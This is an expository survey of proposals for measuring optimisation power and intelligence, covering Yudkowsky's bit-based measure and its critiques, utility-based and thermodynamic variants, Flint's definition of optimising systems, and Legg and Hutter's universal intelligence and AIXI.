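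Yudkowsky also applies his measure to objects. A Toyota Corolla contains on the order of 10²⁹ atoms, and hardly any arrangement of them would make a vehicle. He calls the Corolla optimised but not optimal, since a few arrangements would make a faster or safer car. Nobody could count these arrangements, and he accepts that exact calculation is impossible for most real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

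### Surprise as evidence

Yudkowsky interprets the number as a degree of surprise. Someone who believed that nothing was optimising would be 2 bits surprised to find the car in one of the two best bays, and about 20 bits surprised by a one-in-a-million result. He concludes that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimisation process, which need not be a mind. He agrees with creationists that atoms shaken in a box would never form a rabbit, but says creationists overlook natural selection, which keeps useful accidents and builds on them.

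This reasoning is only safe if the preferences are not made up after the outcome is known. Thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the general problem that any behaviour might count as optimising something unless there is some limit on which preferences are plausible.

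Yudkowsky requires that a claim about goals shorten the description of what happens. For 30 coin tosses, stating the goal "this exact sequence" takes about 30 bits, as many as reporting the tosses themselves, so it shortens nothing. The short statement "Deep Blue is trying to win" lets us predict the result of one game after another, even though Deep Blue's opponents cannot predict its moves. Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler description work as well. If a coin always comes up heads, we can predict the tosses without supposing that it has a goal.

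Observers can sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing its final goal. If explorers found alien machinery wired with flexible cables that superconduct at high temperatures, they could infer that something had optimised the cables for carrying electricity, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that treating the score as evidence repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. It doesn't account for how probable the result would be if there were an effect. If any optimiser would certainly achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

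The commenter is right. Using an outcome as evidence of an optimiser requires comparing the outcome's probability with an optimiser to its probability without one, and Yudkowsky's formula includes only the probability without one. But the objection does not apply when bits are used to score a process already known to be at work. Even if everybody knows who parked the car, the 2 bits still measure how rarely chance would have done as well.

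### When bits add up

Information from independent sources adds up, and one might expect optimisation power to do the same. Suppose a driver parks one car in each of two eight-bay car parks and gets the second-best bay both times. Each result scores 2 bits. Of the 64 possible pairs of bays, four are at least as good in both car parks, so the combined result has a fraction of 4/64 and scores 4 bits.

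That calculation leaves some pairs unranked. It does not settle whether the best bay in one car park and the third best in the other is better or worse than two second-best bays. Yudkowsky's procedure requires a complete ranking, and the total depends on which one the driver has:

| How the driver ranks pairs of bays | Pairs at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good in both (incomplete) | 4 | 4.0 |
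| By the sum of the two places | 6 | 3.4 |
| By the first car park, with the second breaking ties | 10 | 2.7 |
| By the better of the two places, with the worse breaking ties | 16 | 2.0 |

A complete ranking that respects both car parks gives at most 4 bits, because the original four pairs always count. If the driver gets the best bay in both, every such ranking gives 6 bits. So bits from separate problems add up reliably when each result is the best possible, but otherwise the sum may exceed the correct total.

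The total number of bits over many tasks measures work done, and the average per task is a better guide to ability. Another commenter imagined a robot that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. It scores 3 bits after one round and 6 bits after two, but using it twice doesn't make it more powerful. Yudkowsky makes a related point about Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the machine has to optimise each game separately.

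### Efficient and cross-domain

When Hanson questioned the measure, Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he defended this definition in a post of the same name on 28 October 2008.

A domain is a field of activity such as chess or dam building. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who watches both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Yudkowsky remarks that Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking it off the table, if the rules had allowed it. The kick needs very little optimisation, but it belongs to a domain that Deep Blue could not model.

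People are not fully general either. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that unaided humans cannot learn to play chess as well as the best machines. It treats generality as a matter of degree, with people far more general than a program like Deep Blue.

The word "efficient" is meant to exclude natural selection, which works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. It did this through trial and error with enormous numbers of organisms over billions of years, whereas an engineer can rule out most bad designs without building them. Yudkowsky therefore calls evolution stupid by human standards. He suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

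Yudkowsky therefore rejects a proposal he once heard from a senior AI researcher to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. He counts these as resources the system uses. By that reasoning, Kurzweil's charts show how much computation a machine has available, and its intelligence depends on what it achieves with that computation. Legg and Hutter would leave these resources out of a measure of intelligence.

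### Brute force

Exhaustive search shows most clearly why the measure needs to count resources. It tries every possibility and keeps the best, so it always finds the best outcome eventually. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that this crude method usually scores highest if the measure ignores time and resources.

A participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* replied that the outcome already reflects time limits. Suppose an AI will be smashed in a year unless it produces something. If it spends the year on an exhaustive search and produces nothing, it scores zero. The critic largely accepted this, but insisted that somebody must state the limits, since ten minutes and ten years of searching would get different scores. The reply was that only a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, has a score, not an algorithm by itself.

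This answer works well for large problems. A computer that tests a billion passwords a second can get through 2⁴⁰ of them in about 18 minutes, but it would need 38 million years for 2⁸⁰. On the 40-bit problem, however, brute force gets the same score as an ingenious shortcut, and the two differ only in the resources they use.

### Wealth and power

Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A commenter on Yudkowsky's preceding post, *Aiming at the Target* (2008), asked how he would avoid confusing intelligence with power. The problem affects any definition based on achieving goals. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls giving such a definition in conversation and then being asked whether it made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

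The comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* include an example that involves no political skill, in which a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant AI stored on a disk, with no connection to anything it could affect, would score zero however well it thought.

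One commenter replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys an iPhone benefits from the minds of its engineers. That may be true, but the intelligence still belongs to the engineers. Yudkowsky again replies that we should divide optimisation power by the resources used. This works reasonably well for a president, whose armies and budgets clearly count as resources, but it is harder to apply to the village idiot. If his resource is the fortune, he uses it no better than anyone else would, but if it is the password, he looks like a genius because he got an enormous result from a dozen characters. Defining intelligence as "efficient" optimisation doesn't settle which of these to count.

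### Results without effort

Two problems can also yield the same number of bits but differ greatly in difficulty. One commenter compared two tasks whose answers are strings of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although almost anybody would find the task harder.

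Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. The first task would be the harder of the two for someone who submitted random strings and was told only "right" or "wrong". He thinks what people call impressive depends on which solutions seem obvious to them, and that optimisation power is a simpler notion that one could use to explain impressiveness.

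The discussion of Armstrong's question compares a more troublesome pair of problems. Finding the number *y* for which x + y = z takes one subtraction. Finding values that make a logical formula true can be extremely hard, and no known method is always fast. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either one. A pocket calculator that solves the first would then get the same score as a machine that could quickly solve any problem of the second kind, although the second machine would be vastly more useful.

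For such cases, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky's follow-up, considers how hard it is to find an algorithm that solves the problem. A method for subtraction is easy to find, while a fast method for all logical formulas may not exist. But he also says that a search space has no absolute difficulty except its difficulty for random selection. Otherwise, difficulty depends on the searcher. Natural selection climbs a smooth slope in small steps, while a person can work out the slope's shape and jump ahead. Measuring how hard an algorithm is to find therefore requires another baseline, this time over algorithms.

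### The parts without a formula

Only one of the three words in Yudkowsky's definition, "optimization", has a formula. Hanson told him that just dividing optimization power by resources made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky admits that doing so is "handwaving". He imagines one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he suspects the second mind is much better designed. An 80-bit result is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, and a blind searcher would gain only about one bit by doubling the number of tries.

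Dividing bits by the number of tries can give the same method different scores. A thousand random tries typically produce a result worth roughly 10 bits, and a million produce one worth roughly 20. The shorter search therefore scores 0.01 bits per try and the longer one 0.00002, although both use random guessing.

Hanson proposed using a production function, which economists use to relate output to each of several inputs. It would show how much performance improves with a little more memory or time. Yudkowsky replied that this also divides output by resources, only in smaller amounts, and that it still needs a common unit for different inputs. Economists can use market prices, but somebody has to set them, and Yudkowsky noted that "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". Information is especially hard to price because a second copy of a file adds almost nothing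 to the first.

Yudkowsky concludes that he may have to settle for a partial ordering. A machine that gets better results than another with the same resources ranks higher, but if one needs less time and the other less memory, it may be impossible to rank them. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives up the single number that made optimisation power attractive.

Yudkowsky also leaves "cross-domain" imprecise. He does not list the domains, weight them or explain how to combine bits from chess with bits from medicine. A commenter asked him for one worked example that gave a figure for intelligence as well as for optimisation power. The commenter also noted that Yudkowsky could not simply include every domain because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, all methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky does say that nothing should count as highly intelligent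 if it could not build a wooden wagon, given hands and the wish to do so. This test rules out Deep Blue, but it does not help to compare two systems that can both build the wagon when one is better at medicine and the other at law.

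## Can optimisation power be measured without arbitrary choices?

Yudkowsky's formula turns a preference ordering and a baseline distribution into bits, but someone has to supply both. The driver who gets the second-nearest of the eight bays scores 2 bits only if every bay is equally likely by default. If the ticket machine is by the door, and drivers who don't care where they park therefore take one of the two nearest bays half the time, the same result scores 1 bit.

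### What a baseline can change

For two definite outcomes, a new baseline changes the gap between the scores but never puts the worse outcome ahead. Averages have no such protection. With equally likely bays, a steady driver who always gets the second-best bay ties with an erratic one who has an even chance of the best and the fourth best. Other baselines break the tie:

| Baseline | Steady driver (bits) | Erratic driver (bits) |
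|---|---|---|
| All eight bays equally likely | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The two nearest 1/4 each, the others 1/12 each | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| The nearest 1/2, the others 1/14 each | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Whoever picks the baseline can therefore decide which driver counts as the better optimiser.

The score also depends on which outcomes are listed as possible. If a machine tries to print the smallest non-negative number it can and prints 0, it scores about 33 bits on a printer that allows ten digits and 66 bits on one that allows twenty, although the task is no harder. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews several versions of the measure, pointed out that if the list included a huge number of ways to break the laws of physics, all ranked low, anybody who left those laws intact would score very high. The commenter proposed weighting each outcome by how probable it would be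 without the optimiser, which makes the score depend on the baseline again.

### Beliefs and facts

If the baseline is somebody's beliefs, it is unclear how the score can be a fact about the driver. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic argued that the more you know about how an agent works, the less its success surprises you, so nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Another observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. This difference is a fact about the world, and the second critic wanted a measure that captured it without relying on anyone's expectations.

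Another participant answered with the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose its builder thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. Learning exactly how the robot works does not change the score, because the baseline concerns only the room without the robot. Learning more about that room can raise or lower it. If the builder discovers that a cleaner comes on half of all days, for example, the score drops to 1 bit.

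This reply refutes the claim that nothing counts as an optimiser once we know enough about it, but the 11 bits still depend on the builder's estimate. The same participant suggested replacing the estimate with an experiment in which someone sets up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and records what happens. The experimenter has to decide how alike the two rooms must be. If they match in every detail that matters, the room without the robot ends up the same way every time, and the robot's score is either zero or infinite. The experimenter can get a figure like 11 bits only by letting the rooms vary, and the figure depends on how much they vary. Giving simpler outcomes more weight would avoid relying on anyone's opinion of the room, but that is also a choice of baseline, and it depends on the reference machine.

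It can be hard to imagine what would happen without the optimiser. Yudkowsky described a friend driving him to an airport through a city he didn't know. He couldn't predict a single turn, but he could predict that they would arrive. Because his actual beliefs already make arrival very likely, he needs to imagine a driver who turns at random to get a useful baseline. This removes the friend's skill but keeps the car and the streets. He can do this only because he already knows that the driver is the skilled part of the scene. The measure is therefore poorly suited to finding optimisers, although it can be used to score one that has already been identified.

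### Armstrong's objections

Stuart Armstrong, who had asked in *How to measure optimisation power* whether anyone had a fully defined measure, set out his objections in another 2012 post. He accepted that an idiot king outscores a brilliant peasant, since he wanted to measure how powerful a system is in practice. He was more troubled that ambitious goals lower the score. A machine gets a high score if its goal is to write a brilliant sonnet and it succeeds. The same machine scores much lower if its goal is to write the sonnet in the Andromeda galaxy, because it never comes near its best outcomes, yet it is plausibly more dangerous with that goal. Armstrong considered measuring how well a system does when people try to stop it, but a powerful machine with a nearly impossible goal would score low on that too.

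For uncertain results, he looked for a better method than averaging bits. He tried treating every gamble as a separate outcome and spreading the baseline evenly over all of them. There are infinitely many gambles, and certainty of the best outcome is just one, so its probability is zero and its score is infinite. If a gamble's score were still the average of its outcomes' scores, a plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, would also score infinitely. It would then beat a guarantee of the second-best outcome, which is absurd.

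His most basic objection is that the baseline describes a world without the system, while the achieved outcome belongs to a world with it. Strictly, the two worlds share no states. Somebody has to treat "tidy room with robot" and "tidy room without robot" as the same outcome, and decide which other differences to ignore. This is easy for a tidy room but much harder for a machine that changes everything around it.

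### From rankings to utilities

Many of these problems come from using only a ranking of outcomes, so an obvious fix is to use a utility function. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that getting the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

Utilities, like Celsius temperatures, have no natural zero or unit, so changing either should leave the score unchanged. This caused a problem for Alex Altair, a researcher on the theory of optimisation, when he tried to use the rate at which utility changes. If a plan raises the average walking time saved from 20 seconds to 50, the gain is 150 percent. If the zero point is moved so that every figure is 100 seconds higher, the same plan raises the average from 120 to 150, a gain of only 25 percent.

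*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome, *w*:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ]

The fraction is the share of the default expected utility, measured from the minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For example, if four equally likely bays save 0, 10, 50 and 60 seconds, the best bay contributes 60 of the total 120, or half, so getting it scores 1 bit. Changing the zero point or the unit of utility doesn't change the score.

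Adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of minus one million and a probability of zero makes all four real bays look almost equally good when measured from it, so the best one contributes about a quarter of the total. Under the post's formula, this raises the score towards Yudkowsky's figure, which here is 2 bits, although the post concludes that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. Either way, an impossible outcome has changed the score, and if it is bad enough, the utilities of the real outcomes have almost no effect. The formula also fails at its original purpose. With three outcomes, the second best always scores zero, however close it is to the best, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total. A commenter suggested measuring from the default outcome instead, but that makes the total zero, and the formula divides by the total.

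John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, had found a different link between utilities and bits. It turns a utility function into a probability distribution:

q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y)

An efficient code gives an outcome of probability *q* a description of −log₂ q bits. Better outcomes have higher probabilities here, and so shorter descriptions, which makes maximising expected utility the same as minimising expected description length. The equivalence is exact, but it sets one unit of utility equal to one bit. If the driver measures utility in seconds saved, a bay that saves 60 seconds beats one that saves 50 by 10 bits. If the driver measures it in minutes, the difference is a sixth of a bit. Wentworth's theorem therefore explains what maximising means, but does not provide a unit for measuring how much of it has occurred.

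### Conditions that conflict

After these failures, a sequel to the post, published in August 2023, listed what a good measure should do. Let *p* be the baseline distribution, *q* and *r* the distributions that two actions produce, and U(q) the expected utility under *q*. The formal conditions on the score OP(p, q, u) are these:

| Condition | Statement |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly |
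| No fixed unit | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0 |
| No fixed zero | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every β |
| No gain, no score | OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever U(q) = U(p) |
| Strict monotonicity | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever U(q) > U(r) |
| Linearity | OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ from 0 to 1 |

The last condition is informal. The measure should be "interesting" and "not weird", and it should give insights that expected utility alone would not.

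Yudkowsky's measure meets only linearity and the two conditions on units and zeros. It breaks continuity because the score for a driver in the best of eight bays drops from 3 bits to 2 when the next bay becomes exactly as good. It also breaks monotonicity. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, being sure of the middle one scores 0.58 bits, while an even chance of the worst and the best scores 0.79, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

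The main argument that no measure can meet all the conditions goes as follows. By linearity, the score of an action is an average of scores for single outcomes. By monotonicity, those averages must rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory, implies that two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. Since a plan with no gain must score zero, only one form remains:

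OP(p, q, u) = c × (U(q) − U(p))

Here *c* is a positive scaling factor, which may depend on *p* and *u*. The formal conditions therefore give the gain in expected utility again, which the informal condition rules out as uninteresting.

The sequel calls this moderately strong evidence rather than a proof, because a clever choice of *c* might still yield something new. Taken literally, though, the formal conditions already contradict each other. Multiplying a utility function by ever smaller positive numbers must leave its score unchanged, but the function approaches one that rates all outcomes equally, whose score must be zero. Continuity would then make every score zero, which violates monotonicity. Excluding agents who are indifferent to everything removes this contradiction, but the main argument still holds.

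A commenter on the first post proposed dividing the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, and this version of the formula is more useful than the word "uninteresting" suggests. In the four-bay example, the default average is 30 seconds and the standard deviation is about 25, so the best bay scores 1.2 standard deviations. The imaginary disaster does not change this score because its probability is zero. Researchers in medicine and psychology report the effects of treatments in much the same way. But the score is no longer in bits, and it still needs a baseline.

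The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up linearity instead. His measure credits an action with the least disturbance to the baseline that would have produced a result at least as good:

OP(p, q, u) = the smallest D(p‖r) among all r with U(r) ≥ U(q)

D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/r(x))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. An action that changes a great deal without improving anything scores zero. A matching formula gives a negative score to an action that makes things worse.

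If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, Garrabrant's measure gives 0.21 bits for raising the chance of the good one to 3/4, 2.3 bits for raising it to 99 percent, and infinitely many for making it certain. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit for certainty. Garrabrant's would too if the two distributions were swapped in *D*, which is not symmetrical. His proposal therefore keeps the baseline and adds a choice of how to measure disturbance.

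Altair concluded that optimisation does not need utilities. In the comments on the first post, he argued that agents need them because they have to choose between uncertain prospects, while optimisation is only movement up an ordering. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) objects that most real environments are uncertain, so comparing two optimisers usually means comparing gambles, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough for that. It also points out that someone must choose when to measure the result. For example, a driver who parks in the ambulance space by the door has the best result after a minute and perhaps the worst after an hour.

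### Systems that recover

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without the baseline distribution. Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when disturbed on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the guess still ends up at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Likewise, if someone removes a wall from a half-built house at night, the builders put it back in the morning. But if someone nudges one of the balls moving on a billiard table, the balls come to rest in different places, so the table is not an optimising system.

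This handles a case that causes problems for measures based on improbability. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, had observed that a bottle cap is an optimiser under some definitions, because it keeps water molecules in a small region they would otherwise leave. Flint replies that a molecule placed outside the bottle shows no tendency to go back in. Filan also asked whether a man's liver optimises his bank balance, since he could not earn money without it. Flint answers that the man and the economy around him form an optimising system, and that the question of which part does the optimising often has no answer, like the question of whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

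That answer is reasonable for livers, but it makes comparison difficult. People and machines can have separate scores only where a system divides cleanly into an optimiser and the thing it acts on. Flint's measure of strength, robustness, has no single scale either. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom, and adding a robot designed to move it there makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. But one wrong bit in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top. The robot protects against some disturbances but makes the system vulnerable to others, so ranking the systems with and without it would require weighting each disturbance.

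Flint's account involves choices of its own. Calling a target set "small" requires a way to measure sets of states, and someone has to decide which disturbances count. Flint also concedes that everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays into uniform gas, so the definition needs a time limit or an outside power supply.

The research group Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* states that no formal definition of an optimising system is currently accepted. Dovetail accepts that very simple systems that settle into one state are optimisers, but considers agents more interesting. It still requires a probability measure over states to score optimisation in bits. Altair's unfinished *Draft* on tools for measuring optimisation compares what a system did with its average behaviour from a range of starting points. This method would give even a bottle cap a definite score, but someone must first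 choose the range.

### Rare but valid outcomes

Two proposals from 2026 look to physics for a firmer basis. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, starts from outcomes that are rare when a system is passive but still valid, meaning physically possible, grammatical or whatever the field requires. If such a set of outcomes has probability δ by default and *P* with the system at work, its lift is

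lift = (P − δ)/δ

Adding 1 gives P/δ, and therefore

log₂(1 + lift) = −log₂ δ + log₂ P

When success is certain, *P* is 1 and the last term is zero. The rest is Yudkowsky's optimisation power, provided the chosen set contains exactly the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For example, a driver who always gets one of the two nearest of eight bays has a lift of (1 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 3, which gives log₂(1 + 3) = 2 bits. A driver who does so half the time has a lift of 1, which gives 1 bit.

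Chattopadhyay places very different systems on this scale. Converted into bits, the main figures are these:

| System | Lift | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive matter | 0 | 0 | Leaves the default unchanged |
| Simple feedback controller | 1 to 99 | 1 to 6.6 | Assumed to make the target 2 to 100 times likelier |
| Repeated control | 127 to 1,023 | 7 to 10 | Assumed to double the odds seven to ten times |
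| GPT-5, writing | 6.25 × 10¹³ | 45.8 | Assumed to succeed one eighth as often as an expert |
| Expert human, writing | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 48.8 | Assumed to succeed every time |
| Maxwell's demon | about 10³¹⁴⁶ | about 10,450 | An imaginary being that sorts gas molecules |

Chattopadhyay calculates the expert's score without measuring any expert. The calculation starts from an estimate that English has 5 × 10²¹ interpretable sentences of about 3 to 20 words, and treats them all as equally likely. It then assumes that 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each contain ten million outstanding sentences, and that an expert who tries to write one succeeds. The lift is 5 × 10²¹ divided by ten million.

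The figure for GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, also uses a measurement of how unpredictable each character of a text is. The average was 0.74 bits per character in 197 long texts by GPT-5 and 0.77 in 4,341 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. Over a sentence of 100 characters, the difference is 3 bits, which Chattopadhyay takes to mean that GPT-5 hits the target 2³ = 8 times less often. Nobody judged the quality of its sentences. The rule also gives an impossible result at 0.78 bits per character, where a writer would succeed twice as often as the expert, whose success rate is already 100 percent. Chattopadhyay describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates, but the comparison between GPT-5 and people depends entirely on that factor of eight.

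A further problem is that any cooling that would be very improbable by chance counts as lift, before subtracting the resources used to achieve it. This is why the demon's score is enormous. By the same reasoning, an ordinary refrigerator would score higher than any writer, because it keeps food colder than the room.

### Work per unit of information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, uses physical costs as well as results. The proposal, from January 2026, measures intelligence as

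χ = W/I

Here *W* is the goal-directed work that an agent brings about in its surroundings, and *I* is the information it processes irreversibly, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Erasing a memory is irreversible, for example, because afterwards nobody can tell from the memory what it held. The physical minimum energy for irreversible processing is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. Fagan also uses a version of the passive baseline, subtracting what would have happened from the same starting conditions if the agent had been an inert object. An agent therefore gets no credit for events that would have happened anyway, such as an avalanche it only watched.

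The ratio depends heavily on what an agent's actions trigger. Suppose an operator irreversibly processes one bit in deciding to press a button. If the button releases 1,000 joules of useful work, χ is about 1,440 joules per nat. If the button instead releases a thousand times as much work, χ is a thousand times higher for the same decision. A mathematician who proves a theorem does almost no work on the surroundings, so would score close to zero.

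One difficult choice is where the agent ends and its environment begins. Fagan's rule is to use the boundary and level of detail that make the agent most efficient. But the goals are "externally specified". Without them, the formula counts all the work an agent causes, so someone who bursts a dam by accident scores as high as an engineer who opens it on purpose.

Both physical measures still need the inputs that Yudkowsky's formula needed, under other names:

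| Measure | What would happen anyway | What counts as success | Further choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | Baseline distribution | Preference ordering | List of outcomes |
| Lift | Passive behaviour | Validity | Level of detail, rarity of the target |
| Work per nat | Inert agent | Goal | Boundary, level of detail |

Chattopadhyay accepts this, and calls such choices "not defects of the framework" but conditions for a meaningful measurement. Physics narrows the choices for a gas, because we have good theories of how a gas behaves when left alone, but no law of nature describes how sentences would. Chattopadhyay allows the baseline for text to be a simple statistical model or a weaker language model, and either could greatly change GPT-5's figure of 46 bits.

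If two systems aim at the same target, δ cancels out and their scores differ by log₂(P₁/P₂) bits. GPT-5 therefore trails the expert by 3 bits if it really succeeds one eighth as often, whatever the baseline. This allows a person and a machine to be compared on a given task without deciding how often chance would succeed, but the comparison uses only their success rates, and somebody still has to choose the task.

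## Can intelligence be scored across all possible environments?

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate, so no particular task has to be chosen. It gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. However, the weights depend on a reference machine, and the choice of machine can decide which of two agents ranks higher.

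### Agent, environment, reward and value

The agent and the environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The definition doesn't limit how the agent works inside, so the agent can be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

The reward takes the place of a goal. An examiner can't explain a task in words to a dog or a simple program, but can reward the right behaviour, as an animal trainer does with treats. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but the behaviour that earns it differs between environments.

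In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" every round. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess.

Adding up rewards raises the question of how much early rewards should count compared with late ones. Suppose one agent immediately settles on a strategy that earns 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds of exploration and 1.0 per round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter let each environment determine how rewards are spread over time, but admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. If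 the coin game pays 2⁻ᵏ for a correct guess in round *k*, for example, always guessing "one" earns an expected total of 0.5 and always guessing "none" earns 0.25. This expected total is the agent's *value* in that environment.

### Weighting by simplicity

Infinitely many environments meet these conditions, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is "add two", but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. To reward agents for reasoning like this, Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight:

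Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, V(μ, π) is its value in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's weight. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments:

| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
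|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A does perfectly in the simplest environment and fails in the others, so it scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. Agent B scores 0.1 + 0.125 + 0.031, or about 0.256, so it is slightly more intelligent by this measure. On another reference machine, the shortest program for the first environment might be only 1 bit long, which would give that environment a weight of 1/2. A would then score 0.5 and B about 0.356, reversing the ranking although neither agent has changed.

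An environment's complexity can differ between two reference machines by up to a fixed number of bits, and each bit doubles or halves the environment's weight. A difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the argument from Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. Part of the weighting doesn't depend on that argument. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so for the weights to have a finite sum, they must eventually shrink as programs get longer. But mathematics alone doesn't require them to halve with each extra bit, and they could shrink much faster or slower.

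### What the formula makes of simple agents

Legg and Hutter checked whether the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random exploits no regularity and scores low. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in almost every other environment. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue because it learns simple regularities in many environments.

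The basic learner still misses a lot. In one environment, the agent is rewarded only when it does the opposite of what it did last time, so it has to remember its previous action. In another, a playground slide, the agent earns a little each round by resting at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns 16 times what resting would have earned when the climb began. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs. Agents with a longer memory or more foresight do better in such environments and rank higher.

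Legg and Hutter did not claim to know where people would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from human senses, so they wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning programs.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in 2000. It works as follows.

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K).
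2. After each observation and reward, it adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours the hypotheses that predicted what happened.
3. It considers every possible plan, including how it would react to later events, and averages the expected reward over all the hypotheses.
4. It takes the first step of the best plan and repeats the process.

AIXI explores when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward, and stops when it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights. Other agents can still beat it in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Each "yes" wins the note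 until the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots the player. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say "no" at that point and survive, but "yes" is still the intelligent choice given what the player knows.

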